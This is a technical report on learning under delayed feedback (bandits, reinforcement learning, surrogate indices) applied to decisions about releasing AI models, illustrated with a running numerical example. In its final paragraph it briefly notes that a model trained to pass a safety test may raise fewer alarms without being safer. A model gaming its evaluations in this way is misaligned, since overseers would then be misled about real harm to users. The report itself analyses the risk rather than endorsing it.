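All these adversarial bounds compare the decision maker with the best fixed choice, which can be easy to match when the risk changes. Suppose the system in the running example is harmless for ten cycles and harmful for the next ten. Permanent release would have a payoff of 10 − 90 = −80, so the best fixed choice is to hold, with a payoff of 0. A developer that never releases therefore has no regret, although releasing for ten cycles and then withdrawing would have had a payoff of 10.

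Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, use a stricter measure called dynamic regret. It compares each decision with the best option in that particular cycle:

Σₜ [maxₐ r(t, a) − r(t, a(t))],

where r(t, a) now stands for the average payoff of option a in cycle t. They assume that the risk stays the same for a while, changes abruptly, and then stays the same again. If there are Γ changes, there are Γ + 1 stable periods. For any method that waits for final results, some problems cause a dynamic regret at least proportional to

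√(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)τ,

up to a maximum proportional to T. The second term is the additive penalty for a stable risk, paid again after every change. If the risk changes as often as results arrive, each result is out of date on arrival and the decision maker can learn nothing from experience. The lower bound applies even to somebody who is told exactly when each change happens, because knowing that the old evidence is worthless doesn't bring in the new evidence any sooner.

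Methods for changing risks normally discard old results and rely on recent ones, but delay makes the most recent results unavailable. If a risk stays roughly constant for ten cycles and results take four cycles to arrive, a developer never has more than six cycles of relevant evidence (own arithmetic).

Vernade and colleagues tested this in a simulation with four options and 8,000 rounds, in which the best option changed at rounds 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. They set the delay at 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. Regret grew in proportion to time for ordinary UCB and for a version that uses only recent results. When delays were large, it also did so for a version that knew when the changes happened and restarted after each one, even though the longest delay was only half as long as each stable period. Their method avoided this by using early measurements whose relation to the final outcome did not change.

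It is less certain how close a practical method can come to the lower bound. Vernade and colleagues thought it would be straightforward to show that existing methods with built-in tests for change match the bound, up to logarithmic factors. Three years later, *Delayed Bandits* (2023) still described bounds of this type with delayed feedback as missing and left them for future work. The penalty for each change is therefore an established minimum, and a developer may lose more.

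### Models that are replaced

AI developers cause many of the changes themselves by replacing their models. *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) studies options that expire, such as online advertisements. Each advertisement disappears after a random time, and a new one of unknown quality replaces it. In an ordinary bandit problem, the average regret per step can approach zero because what the decision maker has learned remains useful. When options expire, the decision maker has to keep trying unproven ones, and the average regret may never approach zero.

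The loss depends on how long options last. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is always another untried option, and each option expires with probability p per step. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that the average payoff cannot exceed (1 − √p)/(1 − p), even if a single trial reveals an option's exact payoff. That limit is 0.91 if options last 100 steps on average and 0.67 if they last four (own arithmetic).

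The best policy in that case tries a new option once and keeps it until it expires if its payoff is above a threshold. Otherwise it moves on to the next. For evenly spread payoffs, the threshold equals the limit just given, so it is lower when options expire sooner (own arithmetic). This makes sense for advertisements, since a long search for an excellent one is wasted if it soon disappears. The same logic would justify settling for a less proven model when a developer replaces its models quickly, but only if the developer's payoff measure fully counts the damage to users.

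Chakrabarti and colleagues also simulated 1,000 advertisements with noisy payoffs. UCB did about as badly as choosing at random, even when advertisements lasted 100,000 steps on average, because it spent nearly all its time exploring. Methods that dropped unpromising advertisements early, or chose from only a small subset, did much better.

Feedback in their model is immediate. We can add a lag by assuming that each AI system is in use for m cycles, that harm becomes known after d cycles, and that evidence about one system can't be used to judge the next. The developer then has no evidence of a system's harm for a share min(1, d/m) of its time in use. If d is at least m, the evidence arrives only when the system is no longer in use.

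In the running example, each blind cycle of full release has an expected payoff of −1, and each later cycle has an expected payoff of 0.8 because the developer withdraws the model if it is harmful. The table applies these values to models with different lifespans, each with its own 0.2 probability of being harmful (own arithmetic).

| Life of each model, in cycles | Blind share at a lag of 4 | Expected payoff over 20 cycles |
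|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 8.8 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 80% | −12.8 |
| 4 | 100% | −20 |

Never releasing a model yields 0 in every row, and perfect knowledge yields 16. Releasing each model and watching for harm is better than never releasing only if models last longer than nine cycles, or 54 weeks if a cycle is six weeks. The table leaves out the main reason for replacing a model: the new one is usually more useful. A higher benefit would shorten the break-even life. Even so, a release policy that works well for a model used for two years can do worse than never releasing if the developer replaces models twice a year.

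### Evidence that carries over

Successive AI models often share training data, methods and safeguards, so the assumption that nothing carries over is too strong for most AI systems. A simple way to represent this is to draw each model's value from a standard normal distribution, which is centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.8 between the values of successive models. A positive value means that releasing the model is better than holding it back. A new model takes over each cycle, and its value becomes known d cycles later, whether or not the developer released it.

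The developer's best guess for the current model's value is then 0.8^d times the latest known value, so it should release whenever the latest known value is positive. With perfect knowledge, it would gain about 0.40 per cycle. With a lag of d cycles, it gains 0.8^d times as much, so it loses a fraction 1 − 0.8^d of the gain it would make with perfect knowledge (own arithmetic).

| Lag, in cycles | Share of the possible gain lost |
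|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |

The first cycle of lag causes a loss of 20 percentage points, and the eighth causes a loss of only about 4. Shortening the lag therefore helps most when it is already fairly short. A developer that cuts its lag from eight cycles to seven gains very little, because the evidence is still mostly about models unlike the current one.

The loss also depends on how much the models change during the lag, not on the number of releases by itself. Suppose the developer splits each change into two half-sized steps and releases twice as often. The correlation between successive models rises to about 0.89, but the lag doubles from four cycles to eight, so the loss is still 59%. If the developer instead made smaller changes without releasing more often, so that the correlation was 0.95, the loss at a lag of four cycles would be only 19% (own arithmetic). This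 supports Trager's condition that changes between frequent releases be minor.

Two of the assumptions favour the developer. The first is that it learns the value even of models it held back, which in practice would require very good tests. The second is that a single correlation applies to everything about a model, although a new capability may bring a harm that none of its predecessors could have caused. The correlation might be 0.8 for ordinary errors but close to zero for that harm.

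### More users in every cycle

A blind cycle also does more damage if the number of users is growing. If that number grows by 30% per cycle, four blind cycles expose as many people as 6.2 cycles at the initial size (1 + 1.3 + 1.69 + 2.197 ≈ 6.2). Eight blind cycles expose as many as 23.9 such cycles, so doubling the lag nearly quadruples the exposure. These figures and those below are this report's own calculations.

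If the system in the running example is harmful, this growth raises the loss over the four blind cycles from 36 to about 56. Those cycles account for only 1% of all use over the 20 cycles, compared with 20% when the number of users is constant. This smaller share is a fair measure of an early mistake only if the developer removes the flaw early and introduces no new one. If a replacement model arrives in cycle 17 with a new flaw, the four blind cycles that follow contain 65% of all use. With the same lag, the same flaw harms about 67 times as many people as it would have at the start.

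*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) examines what happens when the delay and the number of decisions that depend on each unknown fact both grow without limit. In its example, a forecaster has to predict one coin toss once, the next ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on, and sees each result only after making all the predictions about it. The coins are fair, so the best forecast is always 50%.

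But a gambler who always predicts heads will often have the better record. The latest coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions so far, so one lucky toss outweighs all earlier mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no forecaster can bring its average regret to zero against both this gambler and one who always predicts tails. This regret doesn't measure the quality of the forecasts, because even the best possible forecaster has it.

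Their solution is to compare forecasters on a small number of independent predictions, such as one for each coin. They prove that if one of the forecasters consulted makes the best possible predictions, a method based on this idea eventually predicts as well, though their bounds on how long that takes are very weak. Applied to AI releases, the method would count a release rule's success or failure once for each model. If a developer released one untested model to a hundred million people and found no harm, that would count as one success.

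## Reinforcement learning: when one release changes the conditions for the next

In the bandit models so far, a release affects what the developer learns but not the payoffs available in the next cycle. In practice, it often affects both. People who use an AI system for a year may cancel other tools, lose practice at the work it does for them or check its answers less carefully. Withdrawing the system then does more damage than it would have in the first month.

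Reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn a course of action by trial and error, usually describes such problems as Markov decision processes. In each cycle the world is in some state s, such as a level of user reliance. The decision maker chooses an action a, receives a payoff r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, however the state came about. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A decision maker that knows the payoffs and probabilities can find the best policy by working backwards from the last cycle. If V(t, s) is the most it can expect to gain from cycle t onwards, starting in state s, then

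V(t, s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(t + 1, s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In a bandit problem with known payoffs, the second term is the same for every action, so only the immediate payoff matters.

Suppose the running example also includes reliance, measured in ten levels from 0 to 9. Each cycle of full release raises reliance by one level, each cycle of holding lowers it by one, and a pilot leaves it unchanged. The payoff from holding was 0, but is now minus half the current reliance level, because people who gave up their alternatives have nothing to fall back on.

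If the system is harmful and the lag is four cycles, the developer loses 36 before it learns of the harm and another 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5 from withdrawal, while reliance falls back to zero. With a lag of eight cycles, it loses 72 and then 18 (these figures, like the others in the example, are this report's own calculations). Doubling the lag doubles the loss before detection but multiplies the loss from withdrawal by 3.6.

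Reliance can also make it better to keep a system that the developer should never have released. Suppose the system turns out to lose only 0.2 per cycle. After four cycles, withdrawing it loses 5, whereas keeping it for the remaining 16 cycles loses 3.2.

### Three kinds of delay

Research on reinforcement learning uses the word "delay" for three different things, and the detection lag can resemble any of them.

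A causal delay occurs when an action changes the state and so brings a payoff much later. For example, the releases in cycles 1 to 4 cause the loss from withdrawal that appears in cycle 5. The detection lag is also a causal delay when the harm itself takes time to develop. A hospital's staff, for instance, might slowly lose a skill and make a serious error only when the system is unavailable.

When a report is late, the harm has already happened but nobody has reported it yet. For example, a fraudster might use a cloned voice in March, and the victim's bank might not trace it to the AI system until June. The bandit proofs cover this kind of delay.

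When the developer observes the state late, it has to decide without knowing the current conditions. For example, if a survey of how much people rely on the system takes six months, the developer may expand access based on how much they relied on it six months earlier.

One harm can involve all three. If the skill takes a year to fade and news of the error takes another three months, the detection lag is 15 months, and the developer's information about reliance may be out of date throughout. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, explain why late observations are harder to handle than late reports. When only reports are late, learning lags but the policy still responds to the current state, whereas late observations force the policy itself to act on old information.

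### Late reports

Most proofs about late reports divide experience into episodes. Each episode has H steps and starts in the same or a similar state, and the decision maker learns from one episode to the next. Regret is the payoff lost compared with using the best policy in every episode.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *A Reduction-based Framework for Sequential Decision Making with Delayed Feedback*, start from any batched method that works with prompt feedback. When feedback is late, the method simply keeps to its current plan until enough results have arrived. If a batch needs 50 results and each arrives four episodes late, the batch runs for 54 episodes. With payoffs between 0 and 1 per step, an extra episode loses at most H. For M batches, the bound is therefore

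R ≤ R₀ + H · M · (mean delay + C),

with high probability, where R₀ is a bound on regret without delay and C allows for random variation in the delays. Delay here means a number of episodes, not of decision cycles. If delays have a long tail, another version of the bound uses the quantile d(q) and divides R₀ by q, as in the bandit case.

A method with fewer batches waits less often. For processes with a limited number of states, one existing method needs only about twice as many batches as an episode has steps. The table gives the delay term in several settings from Yang and colleagues' comparison, without constants or logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and n the number of shared characteristics.

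| Problem | Best earlier delay term | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate options, no states | d(q) | d(q) |
| Options with shared characteristics | n^1.5 × mean delay | mean delay |
| Markov decision process | H²SA × mean delay | H² × mean delay |
| Markov decision process with shared characteristics | none | nH² × mean delay |
| Two opponents, with A and B actions | none | H²SAB × mean delay |

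Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021) proved the earlier result for Markov decision processes in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. As with stable risks in bandit problems, delay adds a penalty that does not grow with the number of episodes. Once the decision maker has a reasonable model of how the world responds, late results make little difference.

Howson and colleagues compared two ways of using late results. Active updating changes the policy whenever something arrives. Lazy updating waits until the number of results for some combination of state, action and step has grown by a share 1/α. Its bound is

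R ≤ (1 + 1/α) · R₀ + H²SA · (mean delay) / ln(1 + 1/α),

again up to constants and logarithmic factors. Waiting for the number to double (α = 1) doubles the first term and multiplies the delay term by 1.4. Waiting for only 10% more results raises the first term by just 10%, but multiplies the delay term by 10.5 (own arithmetic).

Lazy updating has the better proven guarantee for several standard methods, but active updating did best in the simulations. The simulated task was to reach the only reward, at the far end of a chain of up to 30 positions. Lazy updating did almost as well when α was large. For both types of updating, the penalty grew linearly as the mean delay rose from 0 to 500 episodes.

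A developer is in a better position if it can measure reliance promptly and has to wait only for reports of harm. Howson and colleagues expect the penalty to fall to HSA times the mean delay if only payoffs are late, and prove this for one method. The penalty falls because average payoffs are easier to learn than the effect of each action on the next state. With ten levels of reliance, three actions and 20 cycles, H²SA is 12,000 and HSA is 600.

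### What counts as an episode

In medicine, an episode could be one patient's course of treatment. Howson and colleagues give the example of a clinic that learns how a treatment went only when the patient returns. In AI deployment, the closest equivalent is probably one customer's use of a system from adoption onwards. A developer with thousands of similar customers could learn from the early customers when to extend access for later ones and when to require human checks.

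But if 1,000 customers start each week and results take 26 weeks, the delay is 26,000 episodes. An addition that does not grow with the number of episodes can still affect many people. The proofs also assume that episodes do not influence one another, an assumption that fails if customers adopt a system because their competitors have.

The theory fits decisions about releasing a system to everyone much less well, because an episode would then be the whole deployment, and the developer gets only one. With 20 cycles per episode, the developer can lose at most 20 per episode on the scale used in the proofs. If the mean delay were one episode, the penalty of 12,000 would equal the largest possible loss over 600 episodes, which would take almost 1,400 years at 120 weeks each. The smaller H² penalty, 400, would equal the largest possible loss over 20 episodes, or 46 years (own arithmetic, without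 constants).

A developer could try to start again by holding until reliance returned to zero. In the example, this is possible but has a downside. In reality, users would remember the first release and other companies' products would have changed, and from some states it is impossible to return to the starting conditions.

### When the damage also changes

Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, allow the damage in a given state to vary between episodes in any sequence fixed in advance, but assume that the probabilities of users' responses to each action stay the same. Their delay term is H³√D, where D is the total delay over all episodes. No method can make this term grow more slowly with D, but the known lower bound has H in place of H³.

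The method behind this bound deliberately adds a delay, even when feedback is prompt. To evaluate the policy used in one episode, it uses later episodes that could equally well have come from that policy, and it keeps updating the policy while those episodes accumulate. This works as long as the policy changes only a little each time, because later experience then remains informative about earlier choices. Kulkarni and colleagues show that the extra delay adds regret of at most the same order of magnitude as the estimation errors do.

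### Acting on an old picture

Suppose a measurement of reliance takes four cycles. In cycle 5, the developer knows the level at the start of cycle 1 and remembers its own four decisions since then. The standard repair is to treat all of this as one larger state:

x(t) = (s(t − d), a(t − d), …, a(t − 1)).

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis, explains that this augmented state contains everything the decision maker can know at that point. The process defined on it is again a Markov decision process, so ordinary methods apply. Leaving out the past actions can ruin a policy even when the delay is short. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), actions took effect one step late. A learner that ignored the delay did little better than chance on the simplest task, while the same method learned the task when it used the augmented state.

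The difficulty is that the number of augmented states, S × A^d, grows exponentially with the delay d. With ten levels of reliance (S) and three actions (A), there are 10 × 3⁴ = 810 augmented states at a delay of four cycles and 10 × 3⁸ = 65,610 at eight (own arithmetic). A developer that makes 20 decisions will see at most 20 of them.

It does not have to learn about each one separately, however, because the augmented process is built from single steps of the original one. In the example, the developer needs to learn the effect of three actions at ten levels, which is 30 combinations. Chen and colleagues use this structure to prove a bound on regret that grows with the maximum delay to the power of 2.5. *Minimax Optimal Strategy for Delayed Observations in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Jamieson, 2026) reduced this to the square root of the delay and proved a lower bound that matches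 up to logarithmic factors. If the maximum delay quadruples, the older bound becomes 32 times as large and the newer one doubles (own arithmetic).

Finding the best policy can still be hard after the learning is done. According to *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (2023), the computation grows exponentially with the delay when observations are late, but not when only feedback is late. A computer can easily handle a developer's 810 augmented states, though, so the bigger problem is obtaining the 30 sets of probabilities from a single deployment.

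These regret bounds also omit part of the loss, because they compare the decision maker with the best policy available under the same delay. That policy may be much worse than one based on the current state. Chen and colleagues construct a case with two states in which only one decision matters. A delay of d cycles causes no loss because the information arrives just in time, but with one more cycle of delay the decision maker has to guess and is wrong half the time. A developer could face a similar problem if it had to make one large expansion decision on a fixed date, shortly before a survey was due. Shortening the survey by a few weeks might then help more than any improvement in how the developer learns.

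If actions have fully predictable effects, late observation causes no loss. In the example, a developer that knows reliance was at level 3 and has since released, held, released and run a pilot can work out that reliance is now at level 4. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, merge all augmented states that imply the same current state. When effects are predictable, this leaves no more states than the original problem had, so the example's 810 augmented states shrink to at most ten. When effects are uncertain, exact matches are rare, and merging similar states makes the policy only approximately optimal. If each release raised reliance with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise left it unchanged, the developer's best guess of the reliance level after four releases would be right only 41% of the time (own arithmetic).

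*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) points out that a list of past actions is no longer enough when delays are irregular, so its method also records when each observation was made and how late it arrived. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025), the decision maker sees the state only occasionally, and the list of actions grows until a new observation arrives, then resets. An audit of how customers currently use a system would also reset the list, whatever had happened since the last audit.

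### Harm with many causes

When the delay is causal, a complete and prompt record of every event may still not show which decision was responsible. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) defines this credit-assignment problem as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. The problem is harder when the gap between action and outcome is long, when many different sequences of actions could have produced the outcome, or when actions usually make no difference. A date stamp on a late report solves the problem when one decision caused the harm, but not in the example, where four releases jointly caused the loss of 5.

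One approach is to redistribute the payoff by crediting or charging each action with the change it makes to the predicted total. Withdrawal would lose 0.5 from level 1, 1.5 from level 2, 3 from level 3 and 5 from level 4. The method therefore charges the four releases 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 (own arithmetic). The total is still 5, so if the predictions are correct, the best policy stays the same. But the developer now sees the charge for each release in the cycle when it makes the decision, including that the fourth release added four times as much to the eventual loss as the first.

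The predictions usually come from earlier episodes that ran to the end. A developer in its first deployment has no such episodes, although it might borrow estimates from similar products. If nobody has seen that kind of harm before, the predicted loss is zero at every level of reliance, and the method does not penalize any of the releases that lead to the harm.

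## What can be inferred before the harm is visible

A developer that waits four cycles for a report of harm may still learn something in the meantime. A few reports may arrive early, and complaints or test results may give some warning. How much this helps depends on how well the developer understands the link between early evidence and later harm.

### No news

If nobody has reported harm, the system may be harmless, or the harm may not have come to light yet. Suppose a harmful system would have produced at least one report by now with probability F, and a harmless system never produces any. After a silence, the probability that the system is harmful falls from μ to

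μ(1 − F) / [μ(1 − F) + 1 − μ].

The numerator is the probability that the system is harmful and nobody has reported it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the system is harmless. The learning rule in Gans's economic model of AI adoption has the same form as this formula. The table shows this report's own calculations for the running example, where μ is 0.2.

| F | Probability of harm after silence | Expected payoff of one more cycle of full release |
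|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 0.149 | −0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.091 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.76 |

If only the next cycle counts, full release breaks even when the probability of harm is 0.1. Going without a report lowers the probability to that level once F reaches about 56%. In the original example, every harm takes exactly four cycles to surface, so F stays at 0% and then jumps to 100%. If the first report instead had a 20% chance of arriving in each cycle, F would reach 59% after four cycles, and four cycles without a report would lower the probability of harm to 0.093.

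F also depends on how many people use the system and whether anybody is looking for harm. If F is 0.9 at full release, it is only about 0.21 for a pilot with a tenth of the users, assuming that reports arrive independently. If the pilot produces no reports, the probability of harm falls only to 0.166. A developer may also doubt that its reporting channel works. If it thinks F is equally likely to be 0.9 or zero, it should use the average, 0.45. Hearing no reports then leaves the probability of harm at 0.121 (own arithmetic), which is still too high to justify another cycle of full release on its own.

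### Reporting windows

Advertisers face the same ambiguity, because someone who has seen an advertisement and not bought may still buy next week. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites an analysis of data from the advertising company Criteo, in which only 35% of purchases came within an hour of the advertisement and about 13% came more than two weeks after it.

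In this model, each advertisement shown either leads to a purchase or doesn't, and a purchase becomes visible after a random delay. The queue method for stable risks fails here because it uses only results that have arrived, and every result that arrives is a purchase, so every advertisement would appear to succeed 100% of the time. For the same reason, a developer that counted only the uses that led to a report would conclude that every use was harmful.

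An estimate of harm can correct for late reports by counting each past use only in part, according to how likely it is that any harm would have been reported by now. If F(a) is the share of all eventual reports that arrive within a cycles, the estimated rate of harm is the number of reports so far divided by the sum of F(a) over all past uses, where a is the age of each use. Suppose 1,000 people start using a system in each of four cycles, and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of reports arrive within one, two, three and four cycles. The 4,000 users then count as 200 + 400 + 600 + 800 = 2,000. Ten reports would give an estimated harm rate of 0.5%, twice the rate from dividing by 4,000 (own arithmetic). The method also allows a wider margin of uncertainty when many reports are still to come.

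An advertiser may stop tracking a purchase after a reporting window of m steps, so it never learns of later ones. With the UCB version of the corrected method, regret is then at most about

ln T · Σₐ 1 / (2 F(m) Δ(a)),

where the sum covers the inferior options, and smaller terms are left out. If the window catches half of all purchases, this leading term doubles. Without a window, and as long as very slow purchases are rare enough, the leading term is the same as it would be without delay.

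This regret measure counts only purchases made within the window, so it understates the loss when applied to harm, since users are hurt whether or not the developer hears of it. The bound on the number of bad choices is proportional to 1/F(m)², where F(m) is the share of events that occur within the window. A window that catches half of all harms could therefore allow four times the damage of one that catches them all. The variant that Vernade and colleagues recommend for low purchase rates would limit this to about double (own arithmetic from their bounds).

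A simpler method ignores every choice made in the last m steps and does equally well in the very long run. Vernade and colleagues compared the two methods over 10,000 steps, with a mean delay of 500 steps and a window (m) of 1,000. The simpler method lost heavily at the start because it could not learn anything until the first window ended. That early loss would matter more to a developer with 20 decisions to make than to an advertiser with thousands.

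Both methods need F in advance and assume that it is the same for every option. Vernade and colleagues consider knowing F in advance realistic because advertisers can estimate it from past sales, but an unfamiliar harm has no such record. If a developer believes that 80% of reports have arrived when only 20% have, it will estimate the harm rate at a quarter of its true value (own arithmetic).

### An early warning in the running example

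A proxy is an early measurement that helps predict a later outcome. Suppose a safety test available before the first release raises an alarm for 80% of harmful systems (its sensitivity) and 20% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). In the running example, an alarm raises the probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, and a test without an alarm lowers it to 0.04/0.68 = 0.059.

A developer that releases only when there is no alarm expects to earn

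0.8 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × (−9) = 0.28

per cycle. This is 0.52 less than with perfect knowledge, so four blind cycles cost 2.08, compared with 3.2 for holding. False alarms go on causing losses after that, because a developer that holds a system back receives no reports to correct its mistake. They add 0.16 per cycle, or 2.56 over the other 16 cycles. The total is 4.64, still well below the 7.2 that the developer would lose by releasing immediately and watching for harm (own arithmetic).

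A weaker test may be useless over the blind cycles. If it caught only half of harmful systems, with the same false-alarm rate, releasing when it raised no alarm would lose 0.26 per cycle. This rule is better than holding during those cycles only if the test's sensitivity is above 64% (own arithmetic). The same calculation applies to silence, which can be treated as a test with a sensitivity of F and no false alarms.

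### When early signals can replace late results

In the example, the developer already knows how reliable the test is. *Delayed Bandits* asks what happens when it has to find out from late results. Each choice immediately produces one of S possible signals, such as an alarm or no alarm. The signal determines the average loss, which the decision maker observes only after a delay. Write τ again for the delay counted from the next decision. If the relation between signals and losses is stable, the best worst-case regret is about

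√((K + min(S, τ)) · T),

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with the horizon. If that relation can change in any way, the rate is √((K + τ)T), the same as without signals. Surprisingly, it makes no difference to these rates whether the relation between choices and signals is stable. A developer can therefore cope with users or systems that change how often alarms occur, as long as an alarm continues to mean the same thing.

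The method waits for actual losses until it has enough of them for a given signal. After that, it uses the signal's average loss as soon as the signal appears. With S signals and a fixed delay of τ cycles, the waiting adds up to at most 2Sτ², however long the horizon. For two signals and a delay of three cycles, this is 36, compared with a total delay of 60 over 20 cycles or 6,000 over 2,000 cycles (own arithmetic).

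The gain from using signals is therefore small when the delay is short. With three levels of access, two signals and a delay of three cycles, the worst-case rate falls by only about 9%. At a delay of 50 cycles, it falls by 69% (own arithmetic). Using too many signals can make results worse, because the decision maker has to learn what each one means. In a simulation with 14 signals and a delay of four rounds, the method that used signals did worse than one that ignored them.

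### Building a proxy from past data

Early measurements often point in different directions. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them into a single prediction by using two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment, which records who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards. The second contains early and final outcomes for other people but does not record the treatment. The second set gives the surrogate index, which is the expected final outcome Y for somebody with early measurements s and background characteristics x:

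index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The researcher calculates this index for everybody in the experiment and compares the averages with and without the treatment.

Suppose records from earlier AI products show that serious errors per 1,000 users rise by 0.1 with each percentage-point increase in users who accept answers unchecked, and by 0.5 with each percentage-point increase in complaints. In a trial, a new system raises unchecked use by ten points and complaints by two. An index combining the two measures then predicts 10 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 additional serious errors per 1,000 users, before any of them occur.

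This prediction is valid only under three assumptions. First, the experiment's groups must be alike apart from the treatment, as random assignment ensures. Second, the treatment must affect the final outcome only through the early measurements, an assumption called surrogacy. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) formulates this as a requirement that the treatment provide no information about the final outcome beyond what the early measurements and background characteristics already contain. Third, the early measurements must predict the final outcome equally well in both sets of data, an assumption called comparability.

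Surrogacy is the hardest of these to defend. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise pupils' later earnings by improving skills that test scores don't capture. An index based on test scores would miss that part of the effect. Similarly, if a new AI system harms people without changing complaints or checking habits, the index misses that harm. Analysts can't detect the omission from the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

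Surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the early measurements. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unobserved factor may influence both the early and the final outcomes. For example, if experienced users use AI systems heavily and rarely come to harm, heavy use looks safe in past data. A new model that draws novices into heavy use would then get a favourable prediction, even if heavy use was dangerous for them. In the extreme case, known as the surrogate paradox, the early measure improves while the final outcome gets worse.

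Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results from four places. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and predicted them from early outcomes there and the records of the other three places. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. However, employment in the first six quarters is part of employment over nine years, whereas a developer usually has to predict a harm of a different kind from anything it can measure early.

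One proposal is to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) likewise argues for evaluating a proxy before it replaces the real outcome, and develops a way to test an index across many clinical trials. AI developers would need to keep tracking outcomes after release to build a similar record.

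### Podcasts that listeners return to

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, tested early signals on podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the aim was to find new shows that listeners would keep coming back to. The payoff was the number of days a person listened to a show in the 59 days after discovering it, so a complete result took 60 days.

The data contained 8.77 million listening records. The researchers used 200 older shows to estimate how listening on each day predicts listening on later days. They then simulated 180 daily rounds of recommendations chosen from 200 newer shows. Their method, the impatient bandit, updates its estimate for each show every day, using both complete and partial records. It then draws a random value for each show from the values that remain plausible and recommends the show with the highest draw. The researchers compared it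 with the same procedure using other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete records, after 60 days | Uninformed choices for the first 60 rounds |
| Only whether the listener returned the next day | As good as the impatient bandit for about a month, then little further improvement |
| All listening so far (the impatient bandit) | Much lower regret than either of the above |
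| Complete records at once, which is impossible in practice | Lowest regret |

Choosing shows by the next-day measure worked well at first because results came quickly, but it soon led to repeated recommendations of a few shows that were not the best. Eight days of listening explained half of the differences between shows, and a month explained 95%. These shares assume unlimited listeners, so recommending a show to more people in the first week would not reveal the other half. The impatient bandit also did best in a test where the researchers replaced one of the 60 shows in the library every day.

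Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, a follow-up with the same main title, measure how much partial records can help. The value of progressive feedback is

H(payoff | complete records) − H(payoff | complete and partial records),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the payoff is a show's average. If this difference is zero, their regret bound is the standard one for delayed feedback. The value depends on the problem itself, and a better algorithm can't raise it. They also report a significant benefit in a live randomized test, and Spotify now uses the idea in a system that serves hundreds of millions of people.

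These results are strong evidence that a developer should not wait for complete results when partial ones are informative. But each day's listening is part of the final payoff, and data from 200 earlier shows established how early listening relates to later listening. A developer may have only a few earlier models to learn from, and the harm it fears may not build up day by day.

### A signal that pointed the wrong way

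*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that failed. A large online marketplace sent users one of about five push notifications, chosen at random. It wanted to know which message led to the most conversions, such as purchases or bookings, within 30 days, but it trained its system on a same-day signal.

Users who gave the same-day signal were more likely to convert, but messages with a stronger signal tended to have fewer conversions, with a correlation of about −0.8 across messages. The comparison between users made the signal look like a good proxy, but only the comparison between messages bears on which message to choose. With only five messages, the correlation estimate is very uncertain, and Lee and colleagues treat it as a warning rather than a firm result.

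Lee and colleagues reproduced the problem on public data about forest types, where the correct answers are known. The proxy was a model's confidence in its classification. As they gradually gave rare types more weight in training, a policy that followed the proxy went from 50% better than the best fixed choice to 83% worse. They recommend checking the correlation across options before trusting a proxy. But in their own figures, that correlation was still positive, at 0.21, when the policy was already 27% worse than the best fixed choice. The check can therefore detect a proxy that has reversed but miss one that has weakened enough to cause losses.

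The marketplace later ran a new test with a different proxy, chosen after these checks, and found no overall improvement. In one group of users, the system did 43% better than random assignment, but this was an exploratory finding. Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of overall improvement to messages that were too similar for any choice among them to matter. They did not run what they call the decisive comparison, which would randomly assign users to a system trained on the chosen proxy or one trained on the naive proxy. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust an unchecked proxy, but it doesn't establish that the checks lead to better outcomes.

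### When a new model changes what the signal means

For an AI developer, the past data usually come from earlier models, and the treatment is a new model. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that surrogacy requires the relation between early and late outcomes to stay the same across treatments, while comparability requires it to stay the same across experiments. A new model can break either condition. It may cause harm in a new way, or its users may differ from those of the earlier models. If the developer has trained the model to pass the test, it may trigger fewer alarms without being any safer.

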